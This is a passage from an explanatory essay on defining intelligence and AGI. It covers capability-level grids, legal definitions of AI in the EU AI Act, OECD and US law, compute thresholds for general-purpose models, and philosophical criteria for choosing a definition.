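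The result is a grid with a row for each level of performance and two columns, narrow and general:

| Level | Performance | A narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistant Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
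| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

There is also a level 0 for software that is not AI. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and it earns a level's label by reaching that level on most of them. OpenAI made autonomy part of its definition of AGI, but Morris and colleagues put it on a separate scale, so a very capable system can have a high level even if people use it only as a tool.

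One objection is that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property. A program that can do half of all office tasks is neither narrow nor fully general, but it has to go in one of the two columns. The rule about "most" tasks can also produce odd rankings. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, one system reaches the 90th percentile on 51 and fails the other 49, while another reaches the 89th percentile on all 100. The first is an Expert AGI and the second only a Competent AGI, although the second is more general and would be more useful to most employers.

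The grid still improves on a single threshold because it shows that Deep Blue and ChatGPT fell short of AGI for different reasons. A finer measure would have to score breadth as well as performance, and the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues proposed in 2026 are a step towards such a measure.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Some researchers think generality is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even people are not general. Evolution made humans good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising objects, and these seem easy because everyone can do them. Ordinary chess programs easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever, so the researchers conclude that people are bad at chess and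 that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it only counts against definitions that require success at every possible problem, and the definitions from OpenAI and Nilsson require only success at work that people do.

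The argument for specialization is more practical. A system with limited resources has to divide them among its tasks, and training on one task can make it worse at another. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on predicting protein structures. Goldfeder and colleagues think a system that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at each task than a system built for that task alone.

Goldfeder and colleagues therefore propose a different target, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks humans can't do. The measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject human performance as the benchmark because imitating people could limit what developers try to build.

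The mathematical results of 2026 seem to weaken the case against general systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. Writing, programming and proving theorems have a lot in common, so training on one can help with the others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but they also count a single large model as specialized if it sends different tasks to different internal parts, which makes their claim hard to disprove.

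Unlike Chollet's formula, the measure from Goldfeder and colleagues does not correct for what a system knew beforehand. They also leave "useful" undefined, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. Anyone who chose economic value would need a list of valuable tasks, as OpenAI does.

### When the valuable work changes

The list of jobs in an employment test changes over time. In 1900, about 41 per cent of American workers worked in agriculture, and by 2000 only about 2 per cent did, largely because of machines. A machine that could do all farm work and nothing else would pass about 41 per cent of a test based on the jobs of 1900 but only about 2 per cent of one based on the jobs of 2000, even though its ability would be the same.

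When machines do a task cheaply, people stop earning much from it and move to other work. If "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition means whatever people earn money from at the time, machines could keep taking over tasks without ever reaching the threshold. Goldfeder and colleagues make a related objection that the definition is impossible to assess because testers would have to cover a growing set of tasks.

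Nilsson later offered a partial answer. MIRI notes that he proposed testing whether machines can automate jobs, even if nobody uses them to do so, because many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. Testers could then keep using a list of jobs from a particular year, and the score would no longer fall just because the economy had changed.

Even if the list were long, testers could estimate the share of tasks a machine can do by trying a random sample. With 400 tasks, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, as in an opinion poll. The sample would have to reflect how much each kind of work is worth, and someone would have to judge the results.

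A fixed list of jobs goes out of date, as the comparison sample for an IQ test does. Testers could add a new list every ten years and report scores on both the old and new lists. A machine would then have to train itself for new jobs to keep scoring well, so the employment test would measure learning as well as performance, provided that the testers gave the machine time to train. MIRI expected an AGI to be able to train itself for new jobs much faster than a person could.

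## How laws define artificial intelligence

A legal definition of artificial intelligence has to be predictable, because companies spend money on complying with it and may be fined if they misread it. Lawmakers therefore have less freedom to revise a definition than an engineer has to replace a poor test for a robot. The definition should also be hard to evade. If a law covered only neural networks, a bank could avoid it by rebuilding its credit-scoring program with another technique. If it covered only programs that decide without human help, the bank could have a clerk approve every decision without reading it.

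A definition can meet both requirements without explaining what intelligence is, just as food law can define chocolate by its cocoa content without saying what makes chocolate good. Most AI laws take this approach, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from September 2026, would base a ban on a level of intelligence.

Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who draft laws, assume that there is no single correct legal definition of AI. They trace nearly all the existing ones to four sources:

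- a US defence statute of 2018, which lists several kinds of system
- a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which describes what an AI system does
- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill from 2019, which covers automated systems that make important decisions about people, whatever the technique
- the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks

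The Algorithmic Accountability Act defines the systems it covers by the decisions they are used to make. Definitions of this kind needed no update after ChatGPT came out in 2022, while drafters revised definitions that described what AI does. A decision-based definition suits a law about unfair loan refusals, because a refusal harms the applicant equally whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced it. It is less useful for a language model, because the developer can't know in advance which decisions people will use the model for.

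Congress has a further reason to define AI carefully. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the US Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress can rely less on agencies to clarify a vague definition later.

### Researchers and policy documents in 2019

Early policy documents tended to compare AI with people. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and read 40 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. They sorted definitions by whether each concerned thinking or behaviour, and by whether it compared AI with humans or with an ideal, such as correct logic or success at a goal.

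When 86 researchers chose among sample definitions, 65 per cent preferred a definition based on an ideal standard. In the policy documents, 57 per cent of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Researchers largely agreed about which products were AI even without a definition. In a separate survey of 98 researchers, 93 per cent counted the voice assistant Siri as AI, 80 per cent counted automated number-plate readers, and nobody counted binoculars. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them, with 60 per cent counting it as AI. City officials in an earlier study had not thought of number-plate readers as AI, and officials who share that view may overlook the readers when they apply a new AI law. Krafft and colleagues feared that definitions comparing AI to humans would make such oversights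 more likely, because these definitions fit imagined future machines better than products already in use.

The survey by Krafft and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest. Most of the documents it examined were ethics and policy guidelines, not statutes, and laws have since moved towards the kind of definition the researchers preferred. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's definition, which became the main model for later laws.

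### From the OECD to the EU AI Act

The OECD revised its 2019 definition in November 2023, and the EU used the new wording, with small changes, in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, still has the core of the 2019 version.

| | OECD, 2019 | US statute, 2020 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
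|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| How it gets them | Not specified | Perceives, builds models, uses them to suggest options | Infers from input | Infers from input |
| Autonomy | Varies | Not mentioned | Varies | Varies |
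| Adaptiveness after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies | Optional |

The OECD added "content" because an essay or a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. It also dropped the requirement that objectives be human-defined. Developers don't write a full list of goals into a language model, and some of its goals may arise from its training data. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that such a system had no human-defined objective and so was not AI.

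The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, included a list of techniques, including statistical approaches and search methods. The final definition has no such list, so lawyers have to rely mainly on the word "infers" to work out which techniques count.

### Federal definitions in the United States

Section 238(g) of a US defence act passed in 2018 has a much looser definition than the 2020 statute. Under it, AI includes:

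- systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from data
- systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action"
- systems designed to think or act like a human
- techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
- systems designed to act rationally

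The wording about human-like cognition has the same weakness as the Dartmouth formula, because an official would need an account of human cognition to apply it. This matters little in practice, since a system has to fit only one of the five descriptions.

Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, explains that the definition's breadth suited the Department of Defense, which needed to coordinate many projects and justify their budgets. But the definition could also cover basic statistical models, and Dalton warns that it encourages "AI washing", labelling ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. It also doesn't specify how much human oversight is "significant". Dalton thinks the main problem is using a definition meant for budgets in regulation.

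Reusing one law's definition of AI in another is sometimes harmless. In the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), the U.S. Congress reused the definition in section 238(g) to set up training for federal purchasing staff. If the definition is too broad for that purpose, the worst likely result is that staff learn about some software that isn't really AI.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, also reused the definition in a memo to agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo adds that no system is too technically simple to qualify, but it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Agencies also have to list their uses of AI, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells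 them to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. The EU has more reason to draw a narrow boundary, because a needless legal duty can burden a company much more than a needless list entry burdens an agency.

### The seven elements of the EU definition

The Commission published guidelines on Article 3(1) in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements:

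1. **Machine-based.** Any computer counts, including a quantum computer or a biological system that can compute.
2. **Autonomy.** The system works with some independence from people. A program that needs someone to type in data still qualifies if it produces the output by itself.
3. **Adaptiveness.** The system may go on learning after its release, but doesn't have to.
4. **Objectives.** The system has goals, whether a developer wrote them down or they arose from its data.
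5. **Inference.** The system infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. **Outputs.** These include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
7. **Influence.** The outputs can affect physical objects or digital environments.

Most of these elements exclude very little. A spreadsheet might forecast next month's sales by adding 2 per cent to this month's figure. It runs on a machine, calculates without help, has an objective and produces a number that may influence what a shop orders. Adaptiveness excludes nothing because it is optional. A language model that stops learning when it is released is still an AI system in law, although Wang, who makes adaptation the core of intelligence, would say it is no longer intelligent.

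That leaves inference, which the European Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". Its guidelines use the word in two senses. When a system is in use, inference means getting an output from an input, which a pocket calculator also does. During development, it means deriving a model or an algorithm from data or encoded knowledge, which distinguishes AI from ordinary software. A system needn't have every element of the definition throughout its life, so a program that learned only during development still qualifies.

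Recital 12, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, names two kinds of technique that make inference possible. One is machine learning, and the other is the logic- and knowledge-based approach, in which a system reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The recital excludes systems that only carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons".

### Five programs under the guidelines

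A learned spam filter is clearly an AI system because it derived its model from data. People label a large set of emails as spam or not spam, and the filter learns which patterns distinguish the two, then applies those patterns to new emails.

An early medical expert system uses no machine learning. Doctors supply rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" and "if you suspect meningitis, test the spinal fluid". For a patient with both symptoms, the system combines the rules and recommends the test, although neither rule alone links the symptoms to the test. In paragraph 39 of the guidelines, the Commission counts such systems as AI because they draw conclusions from encoded knowledge.

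This classification is open to doubt. People wrote all of the system's rules, so it comes close to the exclusion in recital 12, and in paragraph 55 the Commission mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from those that count as AI. The boundary may lie between carrying out one rule and reasoning with several, but that test could also cover a tax program, which combines hundreds of rules.

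**Linear regression** fits a straight line to data. Given the sizes and prices of 1,000 flats, it finds the line that best relates price to size and uses it to estimate the price of another flat. As with the spam filter, the numbers that define the line come from data. The Commission accepts that such models can infer, but excludes them from the definition because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It treats many years of established use as a sign that a model belongs in this category.

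The scope of the exclusion is unclear. The passage is about systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, but the Commission also names linear regression and the related method of logistic regression in it. Banks often use logistic regression to score loan applicants, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. A bank could read the passage as exempting its scoring program, while a regulator could reply that the exemption covers only the mathematics of optimisation.

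A minimax chess program calculates several moves ahead on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. Suppose move A could lead to positions worth 5 or −3 to the program, and move B to positions worth 1 or 2. The opponent would answer A with the reply leading to −3 and B with the one leading to 1, so the program plays B. The program calculates these values with a formula its programmers wrote, for example one that counts the pieces on each side.

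The Commission excludes this program in paragraph 48 as a classical heuristic, a practical method for finding a good enough solution. It reasons that the program applies predefined rules and doesn't need to learn from data. Deep Blue, which relied mainly on search of this kind, would probably be excluded too. The definition would probably cover a program that had learned its formula from recorded games, even if it played no better.

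Paragraph 48 is hard to reconcile with paragraph 39, where the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI. Minimax is a search method. The chess program can't be excluded for not learning from data, because the medical expert system, which qualifies as AI, doesn't learn from data either. Expert knowledge doesn't clearly separate the two systems, because a formula that values a bishop at three pawns also encodes what experts know.

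The Commission's definition of AI excludes a predictor that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. In paragraph 49, the Commission explains that a system falls outside the definition "due to its performance" if a basic statistical rule could perform as well, even if the system technically relies on machine learning.

Read literally, this means that a large neural network that forecasts no better than the average isn't an AI system unless its forecasts improve. A hiring program that ranked applicants no better than a simple rule would also fall outside the Act, even though bad hiring software may well harm applicants more than good software. The Commission probably meant to exclude only trivial programs, but its wording applies to "all machine-based systems".

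OMB's memo has the opposite rule on simplicity. Neither OMB nor the courts have ruled on these five programs, but the memo would probably classify several of them differently:

| Program | Commission guidelines | OMB memo, as it would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| Learned spam filter | AI | AI |
| Early medical expert system | AI | Not AI, if people wrote all the rules |
| Linear regression | Not AI, at least in some uses | AI |
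| Minimax chess program | Not AI | Not AI |
| Predictor that returns the average | Not AI | Unclear |

Misjudging whether a system counts as AI often has no consequences in the EU. The European Commission expects the AI Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems, because its rules apply mainly to prohibited, high-risk and certain other uses. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what that definition, in Article 3(1), means.

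The boundary matters most for high-risk uses such as hiring. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act and delays the rules for these uses. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to them from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards.

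### General-purpose models

Hiring software has a known use, so lawmakers can attach duties to that use. But a language model may write poems for one customer and screen job applicants for another, so the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, without providing a test for either.

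According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.

Engineers often estimate training compute with this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

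Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²³, FLOP.

This threshold is only an indication. A model that can do nothing but transcribe speech lacks significant generality however much computation its training took, and a model below the threshold may qualify if it can do many tasks well. The number is also partly a matter of convention. The Commission's draft proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the higher figure came out, the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

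Higher thresholds bring heavier duties:

| Training compute | Law | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines | The developer normally has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk", so the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft |
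| Over 10²⁶ operations | California's SB-53 | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |

The 10²⁵ threshold in the AI Act creates a presumption that a developer can challenge. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. California's SB-53, enacted in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ as part of its definition of a "frontier model". Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

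Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, if the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company can use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

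The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

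### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training begins. Suppose a company plans to run 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company then knows that it will pass the EU's higher threshold, and a regulator can check the estimate against the company's records of chips and running time.

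Compute thresholds also separate developers by size, since only companies that can pay for a lot of hardware will reach the higher ones. Small developers therefore mostly avoid the heavier duties. Adams and colleagues compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which classifies online platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users.

Testing capability directly would be more valid but harder to use in law. A regulator can test a model only once it exists, and would have to choose which abilities matter. Developers could train the model on the test, as they have done with other benchmarks. If a high score brought extra duties, they might also have a reason to make the model score poorly.

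The main argument against a compute threshold is that it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but its results were comparable with those of leading closed models at the time.

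Better training methods will keep widening this gap. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in one year would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does in use, even though scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply when models reasoned at length during the test. A developer could also avoid the presumption by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

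These objections are strong against a law that relies on compute alone but weaker against the AI Act, because the Commission can designate a capable model trained with little compute and exempt a weak one trained with a lot. The regulator can then use compute as an easy first check to decide which models to examine.

However, the examination has no fixed standard, because a developer can challenge the presumption of systemic risk by comparing its model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. A model that was among the best in 2024 might therefore lose its systemic-risk status in 2026 even though its capabilities, including any dangerous ones, had not changed.

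## Whether there should be one canonical definition

Psychologists, engineers and lawmakers have managed to work with their own definitions of intelligence. Some researchers want to replace these with one canonical definition for both people and machines. Others think such a definition is impossible, or that it would mainly benefit whoever wrote it.

### What a shared definition would make possible

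A shared definition would make results comparable. If one laboratory defines intelligence by the range of jobs a system can do and another by how quickly it learns, both can claim to have the most intelligent system in the world. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing in comparisons between two people, two AI systems, or a person and an AI system. Chen complains that without such a definition, journalists give AI systems IQ tests and college entrance exams, and the results mislead the public.

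A canonical definition would also make claims about intelligence testable. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* that the question "is ChatGPT intelligent?" is nonsensical unless people first agree on a strict definition and how to apply it. They want a definition that refers only to a system's inputs and outputs, so that outsiders can test a system without knowing how it works.

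Wang is more concerned that AI researchers are working towards different goals. Some try to reproduce the structure of the brain, and others try to reproduce human behaviour, practical problem-solving, separate mental functions such as planning, or general principles of rational thought. Wang thinks these projects may not converge, though many of the researchers assume they eventually will. An accurate simulation of a brain, for example, would not necessarily behave like a person, because behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience. A project that mixes these aims can end up with conflicting design decisions that no technical fix will resolve.

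A canonical definition would give governments a common reference. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is wary of imported definitions but acknowledges that shared ones let audits and legal protections work across borders. Shared definitions also spare small countries the cost of maintaining their own.

Only some of these benefits require a single definition. A claim becomes testable once the person making it states a definition, even if nobody else uses it. Comparing two systems requires applying the same definition to both, but the next comparison can use a different one. A common research goal and a common legal reference, however, require wide agreement.

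### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar dispute over the word "probability" in 1950. He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. In his view it made no sense to ask whether the replacement was correct, only whether it was satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals. He proposed four criteria, and Wang worked out what they would require of a definition of intelligence:

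- Similarity to ordinary use: the definition must apply to a normal person, but can't make intelligent animals or machines impossible from the start. It should exclude a program that only sorts lists, because most people would not call that intelligent.
- Exactness: it should settle when the word applies, or to what degree, without relying on equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking".
- Fruitfulness: Carnap wanted concepts that help scientists to state general laws. Wang adds that a definition should give AI researchers a clear goal and help them decide which features of the human mind to reproduce.
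- Simplicity: a simpler concept is easier to use. Carnap gave this the least weight, and would use it mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good.

A good replacement definition can depart from ordinary use. People once counted whales and seals as fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower definition that excluded them, because it was more useful for stating what fish have in common.

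The criteria can also conflict. Defining intelligence as the speed at which someone solves 1,000 equations would be simple and exact, but far from what people mean by the word. Wang concedes that researchers weigh the criteria subjectively, so two people can apply all four carefully and still choose different definitions. Wang used the criteria to defend defining intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and the computer scientist Peter Stone disagreed in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020).

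### Chen's comparison of six definitions

Chen used Carnap's criteria to judge six definitions of intelligence.

| Definition | In its favour | Chen's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Score on an IQ test | Very useful in research on people | It excludes anyone who can't take the test, and developers can train AI on similar questions |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how developers already test AI | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
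| Maximising reward | Simple, and useful in reinforcement learning | Nobody can measure a person's inner rewards and a machine's on one scale |
| Adapting to many environments | Wide support among experts | It is broad enough to cover bacteria, and it undervalues planning |
| Learning efficiently | Credits better methods and not just more data | It would rank children above adults |
| Predicting accurately | Easy to test | A weather-forecasting program would count as intelligent |

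Chen thinks prediction comes closest, but adds benefit as a second condition, defining intelligence as the "ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Suppose two people expect a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses while they are cheap and rents them out at harvest time. Their predictions are equally accurate, but the second person benefits more, and so is more intelligent by Chen's definition.

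Chen suggests comparing people with machines in simulated worlds where both receive the same information. In a laundry test, the examiner would ask when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then check how wet they were at the end.

Some of Chen's objections to the other definitions are weak. Chen says that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes unlimited data, but Chollet's formula counts all relevant experience against the system. Average scores for abstract reasoning fall during adulthood, so it is also not absurd for a definition to imply that some part of intelligence declines with age.

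Chen's own definition is inexact because it depends on what an observer judges to be a benefit. When an animal licks a wound, an observer who thinks licking helps wounds heal will see a benefit, but one who thinks it causes infection will not. Chen accepts this because the everyday idea of intelligence is partly subjective too. But benefit is half of the definition, and if observers disagree about it, the definition is of little use as a common measure.

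Chen also concludes that the definition can't yet be used to measure today's AI systems, because they lack either a stake of their own in the outcome or "spontaneous" prediction, which includes forming hypotheses and planning without a prompt from outside. The point about hypotheses is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has done very well on ARC-AGI-3, where players have to form and test hypotheses about the rules. The requirement of a stake in the outcome seems to concern whether a system has interests more than how intelligent it is. If so, a definition Chen designed for comparing people with AI would rule out the comparison for a reason that has little to do with ability.

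### How many experts agree

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis surveyed professionals from several sectors about published definitions, hoping to produce a unified message about the goal of AI. They reported preliminary results in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018). According to Chen, 56 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the most support for any of the nine in the survey.

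The survey measures agreement better than asking experts to write their own definitions, which produced two dozen different answers in 1986. It shows that a majority could accept one wording, but 44 per cent did not endorse even the most popular definition, and someone who agreed with Wang's may also have agreed with a rival. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

### Disagreement that evidence may not settle

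In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", many of them from politics, art and morality. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply the words for these concepts because the words both describe something and express approval of it. Two critics can agree on every fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art.

Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" is at least partly what Gallie called an essentially contested concept. The word expresses approval, it has many components, new cases can change how people use it, and the rival parties know that others use it differently. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rivals recognise a shared example. In 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely agreed with them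 about what the model could do. The two sides disagreed about whether those abilities counted as general intelligence, and more test results would not have settled that.

Aguilera Briones therefore proposes a procedure for judging definitions of AGI. An assessor rates a definition low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Does it lead to a test that a system could clearly pass or fail?
2. Does it require breadth, over areas that nobody can change after seeing the results?
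3. Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
4. Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which humans?
5. Does its threshold keep the same meaning over time?

The assessor then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the result, who can check it or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones gives no total score, because a single number would hide these differences. The ratings for five kinds of definition are:

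| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching an educated adult across the CHC abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
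| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only the first kind of definition could support the claim, and only if the chosen tasks were broad enough. The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, including ARC-AGI-2 scores that later systems have far exceeded. The claim is still ambiguous, though, because "better than a well-educated adult" could mean better at a selection of tasks or at least as good in every broad ability.

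Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and admits that nobody has yet checked whether independent assessors would give the same ratings.

Even if intelligence is essentially contested, people can still adopt a definition by convention. They disagree about when a child becomes mature, yet countries set a legal age of adulthood. Aguilera Briones objects to standards that nobody can hold to account, not to shared standards in general. The nineteen countries in one Latin American index produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI, so they mostly use definitions that others have written. Aguilera Briones wants such countries to be able to challenge a definition, certify results themselves and refuse later changes. A canonical definition could be run in a way that meets these conditions.

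### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a mathematical case that "this system has general intelligence" means nothing definite until the speaker specifies four things:

- the set of tasks
- the weight of each task, which together form the task distribution
- the scoring rule
- the limits on resources such as time and memory

Majumdar then sets out nine requirements for AGI, including breadth, learning within a task, transfer from earlier tasks and robustness to small changes. Breadth means that, for a task drawn at random from the distribution,

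P(score ≥ pass mark) ≥ 1 − δ

where P is a probability and δ is the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If δ is 0.05, the system has to pass at least 95 per cent of the tasks, counted by weight.

By Majumdar's relativity theorem, a system can qualify as AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. For example, a system that passes every programming task but fails every task that involves folding laundry has breadth if all the weight is on programming, and lacks it if all the weight is on laundry. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on how the tasks are weighted, but people could still agree on one set of weights.

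Only a system already at the limit of failures the definition tolerates can lose its status through an arbitrarily small change to the distribution of tasks. Majumdar presents a theorem about fragility and claims that "arbitrarily small" changes can disqualify any system that fails any possible task, but the proof establishes less than that. Suppose the definition tolerates 5 per cent failures and the system fails 1 per cent. To disqualify it, someone would have to move more than four percentage points of weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails.

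Majumdar also proves that a system's average score under the least favourable weights equals its score on its worst task. If it scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three tasks, putting all the weight on the third gives an average of 0.3. Majumdar concludes that AGI can't be independent of the distribution. But a system that scores at least 0.7 on every task in the set will average at least 0.7 under any weights, so the theorem doesn't rule out a system that is general across a fixed set of tasks.

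The theorem on robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar argues that a system is not robust if some change to the tasks makes it do noticeably worse on even a tiny share of them. That follows only if the definition allows no failures. If it allows failures on 5 per cent of tasks, a system that does worse on 1 per cent can still count as robust.

On transfer, Majumdar uses a known result from learning theory. If a system has practised on n tasks, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average over the whole distribution is at most

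√(2I / n)

where I measures how much information about those particular tasks the system has absorbed. If I is 2 and n is 100, the expected gap is at most 0.2. Majumdar infers that when I is small, practice results are poor evidence of wider ability. The formula supports the opposite conclusion, because a smaller I forces the two averages closer together.

The remaining theorems concern whether anyone could check that a system is AGI. Majumdar argues that no finite number of tests can settle this for every possible distribution. That is true of borderline cases, since a sample can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 4.99 per cent from one of 5.01 per cent. Clear cases are much easier, because a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent will fail about four of 400 randomly sampled tasks, while one with a rate of 20 per cent will fail about eighty.

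Majumdar also applies Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always correctly determine from code how any given program will behave. Majumdar concludes that no procedure can certify AGI from code in every case, and that an AI can't rely on such a procedure to check improved versions of itself. But testers only need to assess particular systems, and they can estimate how often a system fails by running it on a sample of tasks.

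People who claim generality should still have to state the tasks, weights, scoring and resources, because generality is relative to these choices, much as speed is relative to a reference point. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train moving at 100 is travelling at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Road signs can leave out the reference point because every driver knows that speed limits are relative to the road. A canonical definition of general intelligence could fix the tasks and weights in the same way, but someone would have to choose them.

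### Values and marketing

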